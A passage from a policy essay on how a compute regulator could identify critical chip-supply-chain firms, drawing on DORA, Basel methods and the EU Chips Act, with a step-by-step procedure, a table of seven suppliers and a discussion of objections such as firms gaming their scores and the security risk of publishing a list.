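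DORA gives network position more weight than the Basel method does. Its first test combines degree with a kind of strength, and the follow-up assessment also covers subcontractors and links between customers. More importantly, a provider that is easy to replace can't make up for it by being large. DORA is therefore the better model for a compute regulator, but officials would also need to count the firms a supplier serves indirectly. Otherwise, a sole supplier with a single customer could fail the 10 per cent test.

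### Chip monitoring in the EU

The EU Chips Act of 2023 already requires member states to identify key companies in the chip supply chain and watch for signs of shortage. They are supposed to consider how many firms rely on each company, its market share, the alternatives to it and the effects of a disruption. This is close to what a compute regulator needs, except that the act is about supply to Europe and gives a shortage of cheap car chips as much weight as a shortage of accelerators.

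Outside a declared crisis, the system relies heavily on information that companies volunteer, and the Commission has concluded that this doesn't give it enough timely knowledge of supply chains, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*.

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0*, proposed in June 2026, would replace the 2023 act. It would extend information requests to ordinary times and continue mapping the industry. According to Paulic's *EU wants to secure its place in global market*, the Commission also intends to produce a 2027 plan for managing chip crises and a platform where companies can share signs of supply problems. The proposal was still before the EU's legislators in late November 2026.

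### A register for compute

Basel supervisors can require full data from the 75 largest banks, and DORA's authorities can see the contract registers. A compute regulator that relies on public sources has no comparable data, so its record of supplier links will have gaps that a better centrality formula can't fill.

A compute regulator with legal powers could copy DORA's registers. Each foundry, chip designer and equipment maker would list its suppliers of essential inputs, how much of each input they provide, how many weeks of stock the company holds, and how long it would take to approve another supplier. Any sole supplier named in a register would have to file its own register. This would bring in private companies such as Carl Zeiss SMT, and then Zeiss's glass supplier.

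The regulator would need to stop after two or three steps. If it started with ten companies and each register named five new sole suppliers, it would have 310 registers after two steps and 1,560 after three. Many names would repeat in practice, but a small agency would still struggle to read them all.

### A procedure for choosing suppliers

The following steps combine the useful parts of these regimes with the measures of loss and position. The order matters because if an analyst starts with centrality, which firms get attention will depend on where the data has gaps.

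1. Decide which harm the list is for and how long after an interruption to measure it.
2. Ask engineers which inputs are essential at each step of production, and whether each is a material, a machine or a service. Ask people at several companies, since each knows mainly its own process.
3. Find the sole or near-sole supplier of each essential input, then repeat the search for that supplier's own inputs, two or three steps upstream. A supplier could count as near-sole if its rivals could not replace most of its output within a year.
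4. Simulate the loss of each supplier, and of groups that one earthquake or blockade could stop together. Use a high and a low guess for stocks and switching times.
5. Assess control separately. Work out what each buyer would lose if the supplier cut it off, who controls the supplier's votes, and which governments can give it orders.
6. Compute centrality on the largest graph available and look for high-scoring firms that are not yet candidates. Engineers should examine each one, because a high score alone is not enough reason to list it.
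7. Test the results against missing and false links, and report a range of ranks for each firm.
8. Demand data first where a missing link could change the list.

The first step can change the list more than the choice of formula does. Suppose a regulator lists every firm in the ten-firm simulation whose loss would remove at least a fifth of available compute. If the effect is measured one year after the loss, the list contains the foundry, memory maker 1 and all three clouds. At three years, the lithography maker and the optics maker replace the clouds.

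The number of customers is a good starting point for the sixth step. The repaired version of reversed PageRank can add firms with few direct customers but many indirect ones. Betweenness is a poor choice here because many of the obscure companies the search is meant to find have no recorded suppliers and would score 0.

For the last step, a rough priority for each question is

priority = chance that the answer changes the list × compute at stake.

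Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the optics maker has only one source of glass. The regulator also assumes that losing this source would remove 23 per cent of compute after three years, as losing the optics maker does in the simulation. Asking where the glass comes from then gets a priority of 0.3 × 23, or about 7. A question with a 5 per cent chance of revealing a supplier that could stop 25 per cent of compute gets about 1. Asking ASML who makes its mirrors gets 0, because the answer is already known. The probabilities are guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to spend a year collecting data on the firms that are easiest to study.

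Suppliers chosen for oversight need a different test. The best candidates handle a large share of all accelerators and know who receives them next.

A regulator should keep separate lists for failure, capture and oversight rather than average the three. Suppose an optics maker scores 90 out of 100 for failure, 20 for capture and 0 for oversight, for an average of 37. A firm that scores 40 on each would rank higher despite not being especially important for any of the three.

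### The procedure applied to seven suppliers

The table applies the procedure to seven well-known firms. The reasons, measures and data-quality grades are judgements based on the evidence so far, not the output of a completed simulation. The firms are listed in supply-chain order, not ranked.

| Supplier | Reason to watch | Best measure | Data quality | What to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Zeiss SMT | Failure, over years | Compute lost after three years | Poor: private firm, few known suppliers | Which inputs have one source; stocks of finished mirrors |
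| ASML | Failure, over years; capture | Compute lost after three years; each buyer's loss if cut off | Good for customers, fair for suppliers | How long machines run without its parts and engineers |
| TSMC | Failure, capture and oversight | Compute lost, by plant | Good for main customers, poor for gases and chemicals | Output of each plant; weeks of stock for each essential input |
| SK Hynix | Failure, within months | Compute lost, alone and together with Samsung | Fair | Output by plant; which inputs have one source |
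| Nvidia | Oversight; some risk of capture | Share of new compute it can trace to a named buyer | Good for total sales, poor after the first buyer | Serial numbers, delivery addresses, known resales |
| Foxconn | Oversight | Share of accelerators it builds into servers | Poor | Which accelerators are in each rack, and where it went |
| Amazon | Capture; sudden outages | Share of each AI developer's compute that it supplies | Fair for chips owned, poor for who uses them | Largest AI customers; terms for cutting them off |

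Centrality isn't the best measure for any of the seven, partly because they are all famous and the sixth step is meant to find lesser-known firms.

Some questions about a firm have to go to its customers and rivals. SK Hynix can say how much memory it makes, but Nvidia knows better how long it would take to approve more memory from Samsung or Micron. Only Samsung and Micron know how much spare capacity they have.

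The questions for Nvidia, Foxconn and Amazon are most useful together. If all three report serial numbers, a regulator can follow an accelerator from its first sale to a data centre and see where it was last recorded. A reseller that secretly passes on its chips would then look suspicious, because those chips never reach a data centre.

A cloud provider could also report how its chips have been used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which inspectors check a data centre's record of its work, then see whether the unexplained time is enough for a forbidden training run. For example, 100,000 chips running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of them, 3.6 million remain, which is too few for a secret run at that site that needs 10 million, although a run could still be spread over several sites. Checking the record by repeating some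 of the work would require a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Objections to keeping a list

Any chip expert could name all seven firms in the table without a graph. That is a good reason to ask engineers first, but a weaker objection to using centrality further upstream, where each expert knows only part of the chain. A regulator could easily test whether centrality helps by having engineers write down their list before anyone computes it, then recording which later additions are confirmed on closer review. If centrality has contributed no names after two or three years, the regulator should drop the sixth step and keep the others.

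Firms may also try to lower their scores, as banks already do. The Basel Committee found that banks shrink their positions around the end of the year, when supervisors collect the data. This "window dressing" accounts for about half of the year-end fall in positions, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the committee would prefer to use daily averages.

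A supplier could lower its score by rearranging its companies, even though a firm like ASML can't make itself easier to replace for one week in December. Suppose the foundry in the ten-firm example splits into two subsidiaries, each selling to one designer. Its betweenness of 10 becomes 7 for one subsidiary and 3 for the other, so neither looks as important as the original foundry. The regulator can prevent this by scoring all the companies in a group as one, as both the Basel method and DORA do, which brings the total back to 10. It would still need separate figures for each plant to simulate the effects of an earthquake.

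Withholding information is harder to prevent. DORA's registers help because the customers fill them in, so a cloud provider can't hide its importance by staying silent. A compute regulator could ask both firms in every important link and investigate where their answers disagree. If a firm refuses to answer, the regulator could assume the highest rank in its range, which would give the firm a reason to cooperate. Some links will stay hidden because both firms want them hidden, and the regulator would have to rely on inspections and informants to find them. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking a wide range of claims, including those about chip production.

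Being on a list can also change how firms behave. The Basel Committee worries that banks take more risks if they expect a government rescue. A listed chip supplier might expect one too, and its customers might hold smaller inventories because they assume the regulator is dealing with the risk of a supply disruption. A regulator could reduce this danger by making clear that listing brings duties but no promise of support, and by requiring the largest buyers to hold a minimum inventory of inputs that come from only one supplier.

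The most serious objection is that a list of irreplaceable suppliers would help anyone who wanted to sabotage, buy or pressure one. Naming ASML and TSMC reveals nothing new, but naming a small company that is the only maker of an essential glass or coating could be very useful to an attacker. Publishing stock levels could also help an attacker, because they show how long an attack would have to last to cause a shortage.

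A regulator could publish its method, the names of well-known firms on the list and the number of other listed firms in each layer, and keep the rest confidential. Outsiders would then be less able to catch mistakes, and an obscure firm could lobby its way off the list unnoticed, so independent reviewers should see the full version. This compromise could work for a national agency, but an international body would have more trouble because the governments entitled to see its list might include those most likely to misuse it.
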